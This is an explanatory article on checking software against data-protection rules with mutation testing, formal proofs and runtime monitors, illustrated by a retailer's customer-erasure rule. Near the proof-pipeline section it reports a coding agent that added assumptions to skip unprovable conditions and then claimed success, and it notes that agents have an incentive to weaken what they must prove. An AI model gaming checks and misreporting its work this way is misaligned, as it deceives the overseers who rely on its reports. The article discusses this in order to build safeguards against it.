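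The 85% measures how often a rule applies, whether or not it is right. Overall accuracy can mislead too, because sensitive fields are rare. If 100 of 10,000 fields were sensitive, a classifier that called every field harmless would be 99% accurate and miss all 100. Meta had a milder version of this problem, and now also measures how many fields of each sensitive type the classifier finds. In another case, a broad new rule classified more fields automatically but found fewer of one sensitive type. A trial run showed this before the rule took effect.

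AI also repairs labels and connects them to legal requirements. When an engineer derives a new table from restricted data, Policy Zones may add the missing annotation if the intention is clear. Otherwise it shows an error, with an explanation and suggested fixes from a language model. *From Legalese to Logic* (Kirti and Shivalingaiah, 2026) describes a broader workflow at Meta, in which a language model splits a written requirement into tasks, finds the affected datasets and suggests where to enforce it. The paper reports that its failures include misread requirements and gaps in the lineage map.

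In *WhatsCode*, Mao, Kapus and colleagues (2025) measured how often people accepted this kind of work. Their system at WhatsApp matched privacy requirements written in prose to existing automated checks. For example, it recognised that "do not log a pair of numbers" and "do not log sender and receiver numbers" called for the same check. The share of requirements with automated verification rose from 15% to 53%. Of the 290 changes that added the system's matches to the code, 108 went in unedited, and people edited the rest first. The study did not report how many mistakes the reviewers missed.

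The retailer could let its coding agent add labels without asking, because an unnecessary label usually leads to a refused job that someone will notice. A person should decide whether to remove a label or reclassify a flow, because a mistake there lets the data through without an error.

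## Tests built from simulated violations

A label can show that a store holds customer data, but finding out whether the deletion program works requires a test that runs it and inspects the result. Pipelines already run tests on every change, but these often don't check legal rules, as Mao and colleagues found with privacy requirements at WhatsApp. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) reports that the standard benchmarks for code also ignore regulatory compliance and measure only whether code works.

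### Breaking the deletion program on purpose

Developers often judge their tests by *line coverage*, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. But a line can run without any test checking its effect. In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) give the extreme case of a test that raises coverage but can never find a fault, because it runs new lines of code and then checks only that "true" is true.

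The retailer's deletion program could have a less obvious version of this problem. Here is a simplified program with its only test:

```
STORES = [shop, support, marketing]

def erase(customer):
    for store in STORES:
        store.delete(customer)

def test_erase():
    shop.add("C17")
    erase("C17")
    assert not shop.holds("C17")
```

The test adds customer C17 to a test copy of the shop's store, erases the customer and confirms that the record is gone. It gives 100% line coverage of `erase` but doesn't check the other two stores.

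*Mutation testing* exposes such gaps. A tool makes a copy of the program with a deliberate fault, called a *mutant*, and runs the tests on it. If any test fails, the tests have *killed* the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant survives, and a real fault of the same kind would get through too. A suitable mutant for R3 changes one line:

```
    for store in STORES[:-1]:
```

This version skips the last store on the list, so erased customers stay in the marketing store. The existing test still passes. A better test checks every store:

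```
def test_erase_everywhere():
    for store in STORES:
        store.add("C17")
    erase("C17")
    for store in STORES:
        assert not store.holds("C17")
```

The new test passes on the original program and fails on the mutant, but it would still miss the customer export. The agent creates the analytics store without adding it to `STORES`, and the test reads the same list as the program. A second mutant that removes `marketing` from `STORES` reveals this weakness in advance, because the test no longer checks that store and therefore passes.

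To kill the second mutant, the test has to find the stores independently, for instance by looping over every store labeled CUSTOMER_DATA. The flow check for R2 already requires the agent to label the analytics store this way. The test would then find customer C17 in the new store after the deletion and fail before the merge.

### Meta's Automated Compliance Hardener

Traditional tools create mutants by fixed rules, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than". As Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) explains, this produces huge numbers of mutants, many of them unlike any fault a developer would make. Meta's Automated Compliance Hardener (ACH) instead uses a language model to write a few faults about a particular concern. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe four steps:

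1. Someone supplies a text about the concern, which could come from a regulation, a user requirement or an earlier fault. Meta used earlier privacy faults.
2. A model receives this text, a section of code, its existing tests and an example of a past fault. It rewrites the code to include a bug that causes a similar privacy violation, such as showing messages to the wrong audience. ACH keeps the mutant only if it builds and passes the existing tests.
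3. The model compares the mutant with the original, and ACH discards the mutant if the model judges that both always behave the same.
4. The model writes a test meant to pass on the original and fail on the mutant. ACH runs the test to confirm both results, then sends it to an engineer for review, with the mutant as an example of what it catches.

Meta ran ACH from 28 October to 31 December 2024 on Android code from products including Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp.

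| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Classes (units of code) examined | 10,795 |
| Mutants written | 31,677 |
| Mutants that built and passed the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Mutants that the model judged to behave differently | 4,660 |
| New tests that killed a mutant | 571 |
| New tests that added no line coverage | 277 |

A company that kept only tests that raise line coverage would have discarded the 277 tests in the last row, almost half of the total. The table also shows that ACH killed only about 12% of the 4,660 mutants, so most of the simulated faults would still have passed every test.

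Engineers at Messenger and WhatsApp reviewed 191 of the new tests and accepted 73%. They rated 175 for relevance to privacy, and judged 9% definitely relevant and 27% possibly relevant. They accepted many of the others because those tests covered awkward cases or untested code, so the acceptance rate is a poor measure of what ACH does for compliance. The rate also varied by team: Messenger's engineers accepted 90% of the tests and WhatsApp's engineers accepted 56%, although WhatsApp's engineers rated their tests at least as relevant to privacy.

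### Mutants that change nothing

A mutant can behave identically to the original program even though its code differs. No test can kill such an *equivalent mutant*, and no algorithm can recognise every one. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that equivalent mutants make up between 4% and 39% of all mutants.

Foster and colleagues checked a sample of ACH's mutants by hand to see how well step 3 works. The model marked 82 as equivalent or was unsure about them, and 65 of these were equivalent, a *precision* of 0.79. The sample contained 137 equivalent mutants, so the model found 65 of 137, a *recall* of 0.47.

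If the model misses an equivalent mutant, ACH wastes computing time trying to generate a test that cannot exist. Precision matters more than recall, however, because if the model wrongly labels a real fault as equivalent, ACH discards the fault and any test it might have led to. Engineers do not have to study equivalent mutants in either case, because ACH shows them only mutants that a test has killed.

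Most of the equivalent mutants in the sample were trivial. The model had added a comment describing a bug, for example that the code no longer checked whether a user was inactive, without changing the code. After ACH started stripping out added comments and discarding identical copies, precision rose to 0.95 and recall to 0.96. Foster and colleagues attribute these figures to how easy the mutants were to judge, and do not claim that the model is good at comparing programs in general.

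### What newer models can and cannot test

ACH's results come from Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model that is now far out of date. A current model would probably write better faults and tests, but recent studies suggest it would still leave large gaps.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) had coding agents write tests for 165 applications from written specifications. It then ran the tests on mutants, altered versions of the programs that each broke a single requirement, much as a compliance fault breaks a single rule. Claude Opus 5 did best. Of its tests, 96.1% passed on the correct program, but together they detected only 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra detected 50.1%, and the other four models each detected less than 40%.

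In one application, a command had to accept several file paths, and the mutant ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's test supplied only one path and missed the fault, just as the retailer's first test missed the skipped store. ACH makes the task easier by showing the model the fault the test must catch, but a person or model must first come up with that fault.

Agents also test the edits a task requires much better than their other edits. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) created mutants of code that agents had edited in open-source projects. The agents' tests killed 73.2% of the mutants in required edits and 31.2% in the rest. Unrequested edits are a likely source of silent violations, since a reviewer has little reason to expect them.

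### Tests that protect a fault

ACH produces what Harman and colleagues call *hardening tests*, which pass on the current code and fail if a later change introduces a fault. The method assumes that the current code is correct. Suppose the retailer generated tests after the export went live, and a model wrote one asserting that `erase` contacts exactly three stores. The test would pass. When an engineer later added the missing analytics store to the list, the test would fail, wrongly flagging the correction as a fault.

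Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They inserted faults into 145 past changes to three scientific and data software projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it, and common tools would have discarded even those, because they remove any test that fails on the code they are given. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault.

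These faults were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary mistakes. The cause is general, though. The model had no description of correct behaviour apart from the code. For R3, a test's expected result should come from the rule, which requires the customer to be absent from every store. Meta has an engineer confirm each hardening test, which Harman and colleagues estimate may take only seconds. But an engineer who doesn't know R3 could easily confirm that three stores is the right number.

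The risk grows when a single agent writes the code and the tests and then judges the tests. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) considers deliberate faults especially important in this case. If the same model also invents the faults, it may overlook the same things each time. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) therefore creates its faults by fixed rules, which keeps them independent of the models under test. The retailer could use fixed rules to create some faults independently and a model to create others that resemble real violations.

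### Tests for each incoming change

A hardening test has to pass on the current code, so it can't reveal a fault already there. Meta's newer system produces *catching tests*, which are meant to fail on a change still under review. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system has been in production since September 2025.

For each change, a language model infers what the author intended and lists ways the change could go wrong. It creates a mutant of the old code for each risk, then writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the mutant. The system runs these tests on the actual change. A failing test shows a difference in behaviour, but not necessarily a bug, since most changes are supposed to alter something. The tests never become part of the codebase, so nobody has to maintain them (Meta, 2026).

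The main difficulty is separating faults from intended changes. Fixed rules and several language models first rank the failures. One rule treats any difference as suspicious if the author meant only to reorganise the code. The models' scores reduced the number of failures that people had to review by about 70%. If a failure still looks serious, the author receives a short question, such as whether a value that used to be true should now be false.

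Over about six weeks, Becker and colleagues put such questions to 41 engineers. Eight confirmed a real bug, and four of the eight bugs would have caused severe failures. The other questions were false alarms, but engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss each one. In a separate comparison, the system produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of the changes it tested, compared with 1.6% for ACH. The study covered severe bugs of all kinds, so it doesn't show how well the method finds breaches of legal rules.

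At the retailer, a catching test could expose the R3 problem if the model listed "new store missing from the deletion program" among the risks. The author's answer would be less reliable for R2, because the manager who requested the export would truthfully say yes if the system asked whether customer data should now reach the analytics store. Questions about a legal rule therefore have to go to someone who knows the rule.

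Meta's system runs overnight and tests the previous day's high-risk changes. Harman and colleagues put the usual wait for a first human review at around eight hours, which leaves time to generate tests. If an agent merges its own work within minutes, the retailer's pipeline would have to hold each change until the tests had finished.

### Faults that nobody imagined

Tests suit some of the retailer's rules better than others. A test can check R5 by running the export on an invented customer and failing if a birth date reaches the analytics store. Tests can do little to enforce R2, because the job produces the same output whatever the analysts intend to do with it.

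Even for R3, a test samples only a few of the possible situations. The improved deletion test puts one record in each store, but the analytics store keeps a dated copy for every night, so a deletion program that cleared only the latest copy would pass. The retailer could add a mutant for that fault and a test to kill it, and still miss the case where a customer's erasure runs during the nightly export. The export might read the record just before the program deletes it and write it to the analytics store just afterwards.

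Existing tests and known violations can both suggest more faults to simulate. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gives a model the existing tests and tells it to look for faults they would miss before it writes a mutant. *GDPR-Bench-Android* contains more than 1,900 examples of code that violates particular GDPR articles, which a company could use as patterns for its own mutants. But each mutant still represents one imagined fault, and its test tries only a few inputs, whereas a formal proof can cover every input within its assumptions.

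## Formal proof that changed code still obeys a rule

Even the improved deletion test uses only one invented customer. *Formal verification* is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification on every input the proof covers.

To prove that an invariant always holds, nobody has to follow the program through every possible history. Two steps are enough:

1. The invariant holds in the starting state.
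2. If the invariant holds before an operation, it also holds afterwards, whatever the operation's input.

The second step is called *invariant preservation*. The first operation starts from a state that satisfies the invariant, so it leaves one that does too. The same is true of each later operation, so the invariant holds after any number of operations in any order. A code change usually adds or alters only a few operations, and each of those needs its own proof of the second step. The proofs for the other operations remain valid unless the change affects something they rely on.

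### The deletion program and a third store

To keep the proof short, suppose the retailer has only two stores, `shop` and `support`. Let `holding` be the set of stores that contain customer data, and `cleared` the set of stores that the deletion program goes through. The deletion part of R3 depends on this invariant:

```
holding ⊆ cleared
```

It can break when an operation saves a customer's record in some store *s*, because *s* then joins `holding`. The proof has to establish that the invariant survives:

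```
holding ⊆ cleared   IMPLIES   holding ∪ {s} ⊆ cleared
```

This is true whenever *s* is in `cleared`. A *verifier* is a program that works out such conditions from the code and tries to prove them, often with an SMT solver like the one that compares Cedar policies. Here it finds one condition for each operation that writes customer data:

| Operation | Condition | If the program clears `shop` and `support` | If it also clears `analytics` |
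|---|---|---|---|
| Take an order | `shop` ∈ `cleared` | Proved | Proved |
| Record a support call | `support` ∈ `cleared` | Proved | Proved |
| Nightly export | `analytics` ∈ `cleared` | Fails | Proved |

Before the agent's change, the code contains only the first two operations and the proof succeeds. The agent then adds the export, and the third condition fails. The solver can return a counterexample in which only `shop` holds data before the export and both `shop` and `analytics` hold it afterwards. Once the agent adds `analytics` to the deletion program's list, all three conditions hold.

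Nobody had to foresee the missing store, as they would when writing a mutant or a test, because the condition came from the new write itself. The proof would also catch a later change that dropped `support` from the list, because the second condition would fail.

The retailer still has to prove that the deletion program clears the stores on its list:

```
erase(u):
    for store in cleared:
        delete every record about u from store
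```

This proof uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. The invariant here is that no store visited so far holds data about *u*. It is true at the start because the program has visited no stores. Each pass deletes *u*'s data from one more store and adds nothing to the others, so the invariant stays true. By the end, the program has visited every store in `cleared`, so none of them holds data about *u*. Stores outside that set hold no customer data, by the first invariant. Therefore no store holds data about *u*, however many stores and customers there are. The mutant that skipped the last store would fail this proof because its loop ends with one store unvisited.

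Verifiers often cannot find loop invariants by themselves. The programming language Dafny has a built-in verifier that uses SMT solvers, but its users often still have to supply the invariants. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that doing so takes a knowledge of formal logic that most developers lack.

### An erasure in the middle of the export

The deletion tests could miss an erasure that runs during the nightly export. A proof can find this fault, but only if its description of the system is detailed enough. The relevant invariant is that no store holds an erased customer:

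```
FORALL u, s. erased(u) IMPLIES NOT holds(s, u)
```

If the description treats reading and writing as separate steps, the export can write *u*'s old record to `analytics` after the deletion program has marked *u* as erased. That write breaks the invariant, so the proof fails and the solver can report the sequence of steps. The agent could fix the fault by making the write skip anyone erased since the read, with the check and the write in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

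If the description instead treated the whole export as one indivisible operation, the proof would succeed without any fix, even though the two jobs could still overlap in the real system.

### A store missing from the inventory

The first proof worked because the verifier had the code of every operation that writes customer data. If the agent runs its export as a separate script, the verifier never sees the write. The retailer might therefore prove something simpler, that the deletion program clears every store in the company's inventory:

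```
inventory ⊆ cleared
```

If the inventory lists only `shop` and `support`, this statement is true, and the proof passes while `analytics` accumulates customer data. The proof is valid, but it establishes R3 only if the inventory is complete, and this one omits `analytics`.

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system). Its proof avoids this problem because it covers a single file that contains all of the kernel's C code. As a developer explains in *Which code is verified?*, the proof fails if anything is missing, so every function in the file is proved, is covered by an explicit assumption, or is never used. The retailer has no such file, and even the cloud provider's inventory would miss a spreadsheet of customers on an analyst's laptop.

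### Proving the code again on every change

A proof applies to one version of the code. To keep later changes from violating the rule, the pipeline has to repeat the proof for each change and reject any change for which it fails.

Amazon has used formal proof since November 2016 to check changes to s2n, its library for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The verification company Galois proved parts of s2n correct. *Formal Methods at Scale*, by Dodds, Launchbury and Magill, reports that these parts secure traffic for hundreds of millions of people. One proof covers HMAC, a calculation that lets the receiver of a message confirm that nobody has altered it. The pipeline ran this proof for 108 combinations of hash function, key size and message size, which took about ten minutes on average. It flagged a failed proof in the same way as a failed test.

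By the time the engineers published their results in 2018, the pipeline had rerun the proofs 956 times, and they had needed only three manual updates. Each update was ready before the code review finished. The proofs lasted because they compare what a function computes with what its specification requires. If a developer reorganises the inside of a function, the solver usually finds the new proof automatically. A change to the function's inputs needs a manual edit, typically a small one. The initial work took much longer, about three months for HMAC and eight for the TLS handshake, in which two computers agree on how to encrypt their connection.

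The engineers also kept a set of deliberately broken versions of s2n and confirmed that the proofs failed on each. One contained a real bug they had found while verifying the handshake. The retailer could use its mutants of the deletion program in the same way, since a proof that still succeeds on a mutant probably proves too little.

The proofs can block only the errors they cover, so the conclusion by Dodds and colleagues that incorrect code cannot enter production is true only of those errors. TLS allows messages of up to about 16,000 bytes, but the pipeline checked the code at six sizes, which the engineers chose to exercise every branch. The HMAC proof also assumed that the underlying hash functions were correct.

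When a coding agent changes the code, the gate should check more than whether verification passed. Vaughan (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent could not prove some required conditions, so it added statements telling the verifier to assume them, then reported success. The pipeline should therefore reject new assumptions and compare the specification with an approved copy. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents that write code and proofs under similar restrictions. The agent that writes the code may edit only marked areas and may not change the specification or add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof.

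A proof can fail even when the code obeys the rule. The solver may run out of time, or the agent may have found a design that works but that nobody has managed to prove correct. A gate that refuses every unproved change will sometimes block lawful ones, so the retailer should keep the verified part of its software small.

### Proof as evidence for an aviation regulator

Aviation regulators already accept some proofs in place of tests. Manufacturers usually follow the DO-178C standard to show US and European regulators that aircraft software is fit for use. Its formal methods supplement, DO-333 (2011), sets out when a proof can count as evidence.

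Airbus had used proofs this way even earlier, for part of the A380's software. Engineers wrote the requirement for each C function as a formal condition on its result, and a tool proved that the function met the condition for all permitted inputs. One requirement might be that a function given three sensor readings returns the middle one. The proofs replaced *unit tests*, which try each function separately on selected inputs.

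DO-333 accepts a proof only if the manufacturer justifies each assumption and the method is *sound*, meaning that it never reports a property as proved when the property may be false. If the proof is about source code, the manufacturer must also show that the property still holds in the compiled program. Some tests on the aircraft's own hardware are still required, because a proof about code cannot show that the computer behaves as its mathematical description predicts.

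The supplement gives credit for a proof of one stated requirement, but engineers still have to justify the requirement itself. The GDPR has no comparable provision on proofs. The retailer could show its R3 proof to a data protection authority, but the authority would decide how much weight to give it.

### What AI has changed about the cost

Formal proof used to be too expensive for most software. The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines per line of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

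Language models suit writing proofs because a wrong attempt does little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so a model that writes nonsense has to try again. People need to trust the checker, a small program, rather than the model.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported proofs for 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic, 2026). They started from existing *fuzz tests*, programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test's expected outcome into a property of the compiled program. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a proof system comparable to Lean, checked them. The table compares this work with the original seL4 proof, and its figures for the libraries come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic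 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Code | One kernel, in C | 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries, in compiled form |
| Property | The code does what its specification requires | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion |
| Inputs | All | Any input under 64 MB |
| Conditions | Compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct | One thread, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor |
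| Effort | 20 person-years | A few weeks |

The cost of proof has fallen enormously, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 team had to write down everything the kernel should do, whereas the library proofs only had to show that the code does not crash. That requirement is almost the same for every library, and the fuzz tests already contained it. The library proofs also do not cover code that the 239 entry points never reach. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first, so those proofs apply to the patched code.

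OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proofs and several hundred bugs found. It also lists risks that the proofs do not cover, including multithreading, code loaded from shared libraries at run time, and faulty hardware.

None of these proofs would catch the customer export, which runs without crashing. A breach of R3 is a *logic bug*, meaning that the software conflicts with an unwritten rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone has to write the rule down before anyone can prove that the code has no such bugs.

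Other projects have proved that code obeys more specific rules. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the main software library for Signal, a protocol for private messaging. They proved properties including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages. A person guided the agent that wrote the specification, and other agents then produced about 6.5 million lines of proof without changing the library's code.

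In a financial example, category.xyz describes a proof that any transaction accepted under a blockchain design can pay its fees when the network carries it out. This rule resembles the broker's credit limit, and it also has an awkward exception, for customers who want to empty their accounts. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, when coding agents were much weaker. It covers a mathematical model of the design, so separate evidence is needed to show that the running code matches the model.

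Verification time still varies widely. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI system verified two libraries in hours, once it had *contracts*, which state what each main function requires and guarantees. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports that 22 proofs about a data compression library took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. People kept control of the contracts in that project too.

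Existing proofs can speed up new ones. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel translated CompCert, a verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The agents had a finished design and proof to follow, which CompCert's original developers did not have.

The retailer's deletion program is simpler than any of these, so an agent could probably prove it correct quickly. People would spend most of their time deciding what counts as a data store, whether backups are included, and what the cloud provider's delete command guarantees.

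### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The main objection to formal verification is that a proof is only as good as its specification and assumptions. The objection becomes more serious as proofs get easier to produce, because an AI model can now write the specification as well. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, divide it into two problems: the mathematical model may not match the code, and the specification may not match what people want. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that does formal verification, but they support both points with independent studies.

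In one study, researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a real data-storage program, in a formal language. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm that Etcd uses. The description passed every automatic check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored almost 100% for valid syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

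The second problem can produce a valid proof of a statement that never applies. Another study gave a model the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model's formal version made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the formal version never applies and can be proved. The retailer's invariant about erased customers has the same weakness. If the code never marked anyone as erased, `erased(u)` would always be false and the invariant would hold even if the program deleted nothing.

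Using a second AI model to check specifications is only a partial safeguard. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Rewarding an agent for finishing a proof also creates an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove.

Supporters of formal verification reply that the part people must trust is much smaller than the part they no longer have to read. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which is one line for every 250 lines of proof but still a lot to review. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing and auditing the trusted definitions was the main human bottleneck, largely because Claude's versions were hard to read. The specification for the deletion program, by contrast, could fit on a page.

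Engineers can also test the model against the real program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents translate functions from the standard Python software into Lean. The agents ran each translation and the original on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proofs, and a second agent reviewed the result. The project has covered 16% of the software and produced 418 bug reports. Anthropic and Theorem did a similar comparison for a small Python interpreter that Claude wrote and proved. The interpreter agreed with standard Python on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were known edge cases.

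Translating code into a model mechanically reduces the risk of misreading. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes tools that convert Rust code into Lean automatically. People or AI agents write the specifications in Lean, based on published standards in ordinary English. The team then reviews each specification against the standard, tests it, and proves general properties that a correct version should have. The retailer could treat R3 the same way, for instance by proving that erasing a customer twice has the same effect as erasing them once.

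A proof about the compiled program does not depend on the compiler being correct. The seL4 project now checks the compiler's output for some processors, although seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* warns that faults may remain in a few low-level parts, such as the code that starts the kernel. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors.

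Bugs found in verified software often lie outside the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program with proofs in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the application's own code, but they did find two bugs, both in parts the proofs did not cover. One was in the software that runs Lean programs. This supports the proofs, but it also means that a company needs to know exactly what "verified" covers. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but observes that people use the term for very different things.

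These replies are strongest for the match between model and code, because engineers can run both and compare them. Engineers cannot compare a formula with a legal rule this way, so a lawyer still has to judge whether `holding ⊆ cleared` captures the legal meaning of erasure.

The deletion proof also doesn't cover the deadline. It shows that no data store holds the customer's records once `erase` has finished, but not that the retailer runs `erase` within 30 days of the request. If a change to the scheduler stopped the deletion program from starting, every proof about that program would still pass.

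## Monitoring the running system against legal rules

The retailer has to check what its systems do to notice that the deletion program has stopped running, regardless of what anyone has proved about their code. A *trace* is the time-ordered record of events that a running system produces. A *runtime monitor* is a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports or blocks events that break a checkable rule. It can catch a fault in the deletion program, in its schedule or in a data store that nobody knew about, provided the trace contains the relevant facts.

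### Checking a formula against a trace

A monitor evaluates the MFOTL formulas for R1 to R4 on the trace, which it treats as a list of entries. Each entry has a timestamp no earlier than the previous entry's and a set of facts that hold at that moment. A formula is true or false at a given entry. SINCE refers to earlier entries, so a monitor can decide R2 as soon as a program uses the data. EVENTUALLY refers to later entries, so R3 may stay undecided for weeks.

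MonPoly is a monitoring tool that takes a list of event types, a formula and a log. Arfelt and colleagues explain that it negates the formula and searches for entries that make the negation true. For R3, it would look for a customer whose data was still held in at least one store at every log entry in the 30 days after their request. It can check a live trace or a stored log.

### One erasure request, day by day

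Suppose customer C17 makes a valid erasure request at 10:00 on 1 March. The deletion program clears `shop` and `support` on 5 March but misses the copies in `analytics`. To keep `holds(s, u)` true for as long as the data is in a store, the program that feeds the monitor searches all stores and repeats the latest result in each entry until it has a new one. It also adds an entry every minute to show that time has passed. All times are in UTC because EU clocks go forward in late March.

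| Time | Event | Stores that hold C17's data | R3 for this request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 10:00 | Erasure request | `shop`, `support`, `analytics` | Undecided |
| 5 March, 02:00 | Deletion program runs | `analytics` | Undecided |
| 31 March, 10:00 | Exactly 30 days have passed | `analytics` | Undecided |
| 31 March, 10:01 | Clock entry | `analytics` | Violated |

The monitor can first report the breach at 10:01 on 31 March. Until then, someone could still clear `analytics` and satisfy the rule. The 30-day limit includes its last moment, so even an entry stamped exactly 10:00 is too early to confirm a breach. MonPoly would then attach the violation to the 1 March entry, where the formula is false.

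If the trace had no clock entries and the next event came from a nightly job at 02:00, the report would not appear until 1 April, the last day of the one-month limit for replying to the customer.

If the deletion program had cleared all three stores on 5 March, the monitor could have closed the case that day. "No violation" on 20 March could therefore mean either that the deletion was complete or that the request was still undecided, so the retailer's dashboard should list undecided requests separately. The retailer could also run a copy of the formula with a 25-day limit, which would raise a warning on 26 March and leave five days to find the missing store.

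A monitor using Arfelt and colleagues' version of the erasure rule could miss this breach, because the rule requires a deletion event for each item of data in a request. If the retailer's deletion program supplied the list of items, the list would include nothing from `analytics`, and the monitor would report on 5 March that the retailer had complied.

### Seventeen violations in a real log

Arfelt and colleagues tested their formulas on the grant foundation's log in which they had counted a received application as consent. The log, from the Dreyer Foundation, held 12,151 events about 587 applications between December 2013 and June 2015. MonPoly checked the translated entries almost instantly and found 17 violations:

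- In seven cases, applicants had supplied a bank account number before the foundation approved the grant, so it had no legal ground to hold the number yet.
- In one case, the foundation paid out money although the log never recorded an approval.
- In eight cases, applicants withdrew soon after applying, but the foundation never deleted their applications.
- In one case, the log recorded the last payment after the entry that marked the application as complete, which counted as using deleted data.

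The foundation had not broken the GDPR, because the log is older than the regulation. But the eight undeleted applications reveal the kind of missing process that R3 is meant to catch. The late payment entry may have been only a bookkeeping slip, but Arfelt and colleagues still count it as a violation because the formula has no exception for harmless mistakes.

Some rules can be written as formulas but not monitored. The GDPR's storage limitation principle forbids keeping data longer than necessary, and Arfelt and colleagues express this as a requirement to delete collected data eventually. Without a time limit, a monitor can never establish a violation from a finite log, because the data might still be deleted later. Data minimisation has the same problem if the formula requires a company to eventually use all the data it collects. That formula is also too strict, since an airline may never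 need the emergency contact it asks for.

A company can make such rules checkable by adding its own figures or lists, such as a maximum storage period of two years. R5 likewise needs a list of permitted columns. The law does not supply these details, so the monitor checks the company's control rather than the principle. Data minimisation appears in 10% of the violations and storage limitation in 9% on the fines-tracking website that Hublet and colleagues consulted in 2023.

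### Observing, blocking and causing events

The monitor in the example only detects the breach of R3. An *enforcer* also acts on the system to prevent breaches. It needs another component to intercept each action before it happens, report it to the enforcer and carry out the enforcer's commands.

An enforcer can only observe an erasure request. It can block an analyst's query if the database waits for permission before answering, and it can cause a deletion if the store accepts its delete commands. R2 needs only blocking, because refusing the query prevents the undeclared use. Blocking is not enough for R3, which is breached when a required action does not happen.

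Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what an enforcer can achieve if its only power is to stop the system. Such an enforcer sees the steps of one execution up to the present, which limits it in three ways:

1. It must be able to judge the policy from that one execution, without knowing what the system might have done in other circumstances.
2. It cannot wait to see whether a later step will repair a breach, so the policy must not treat any beginning of an execution as forbidden if some continuation of it would be allowed.
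3. It must be able to reject a forbidden execution after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider proved that enforcers of this type can enforce only safety properties. One example is "send no messages after reading a file", which the enforcer can apply by stopping the program when it tries to send. "Nobody waits forever for access" is not a safety property because, however long someone has waited, access might still come later.

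A strict ban on information flow fails the first condition, because whether a published figure reveals a customer's age depends on what the figure would have been if the age were different. Enforcers can still apply a stricter policy that blocks such flows along with some harmless ones. The purpose labels described earlier do this, which is one reason they spread too far.

### Why stopping the system cannot enforce a deadline

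R3's 30-day limit makes it a safety property, because nothing that happens after a missed deadline can repair the breach. Schneider classified a maximum waiting time for access the same way. But he also noted that stopping the system cannot enforce some safety properties, and deadlines are among them.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, explained why by separating the actions an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe. The passing of time belongs to the second group. They compare two policies, with time measured in clock ticks:

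- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three ticks. An enforcer can guarantee this by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed.
- After a request, a delivery must follow within three ticks. An enforcer that can only stop the system cannot guarantee this.

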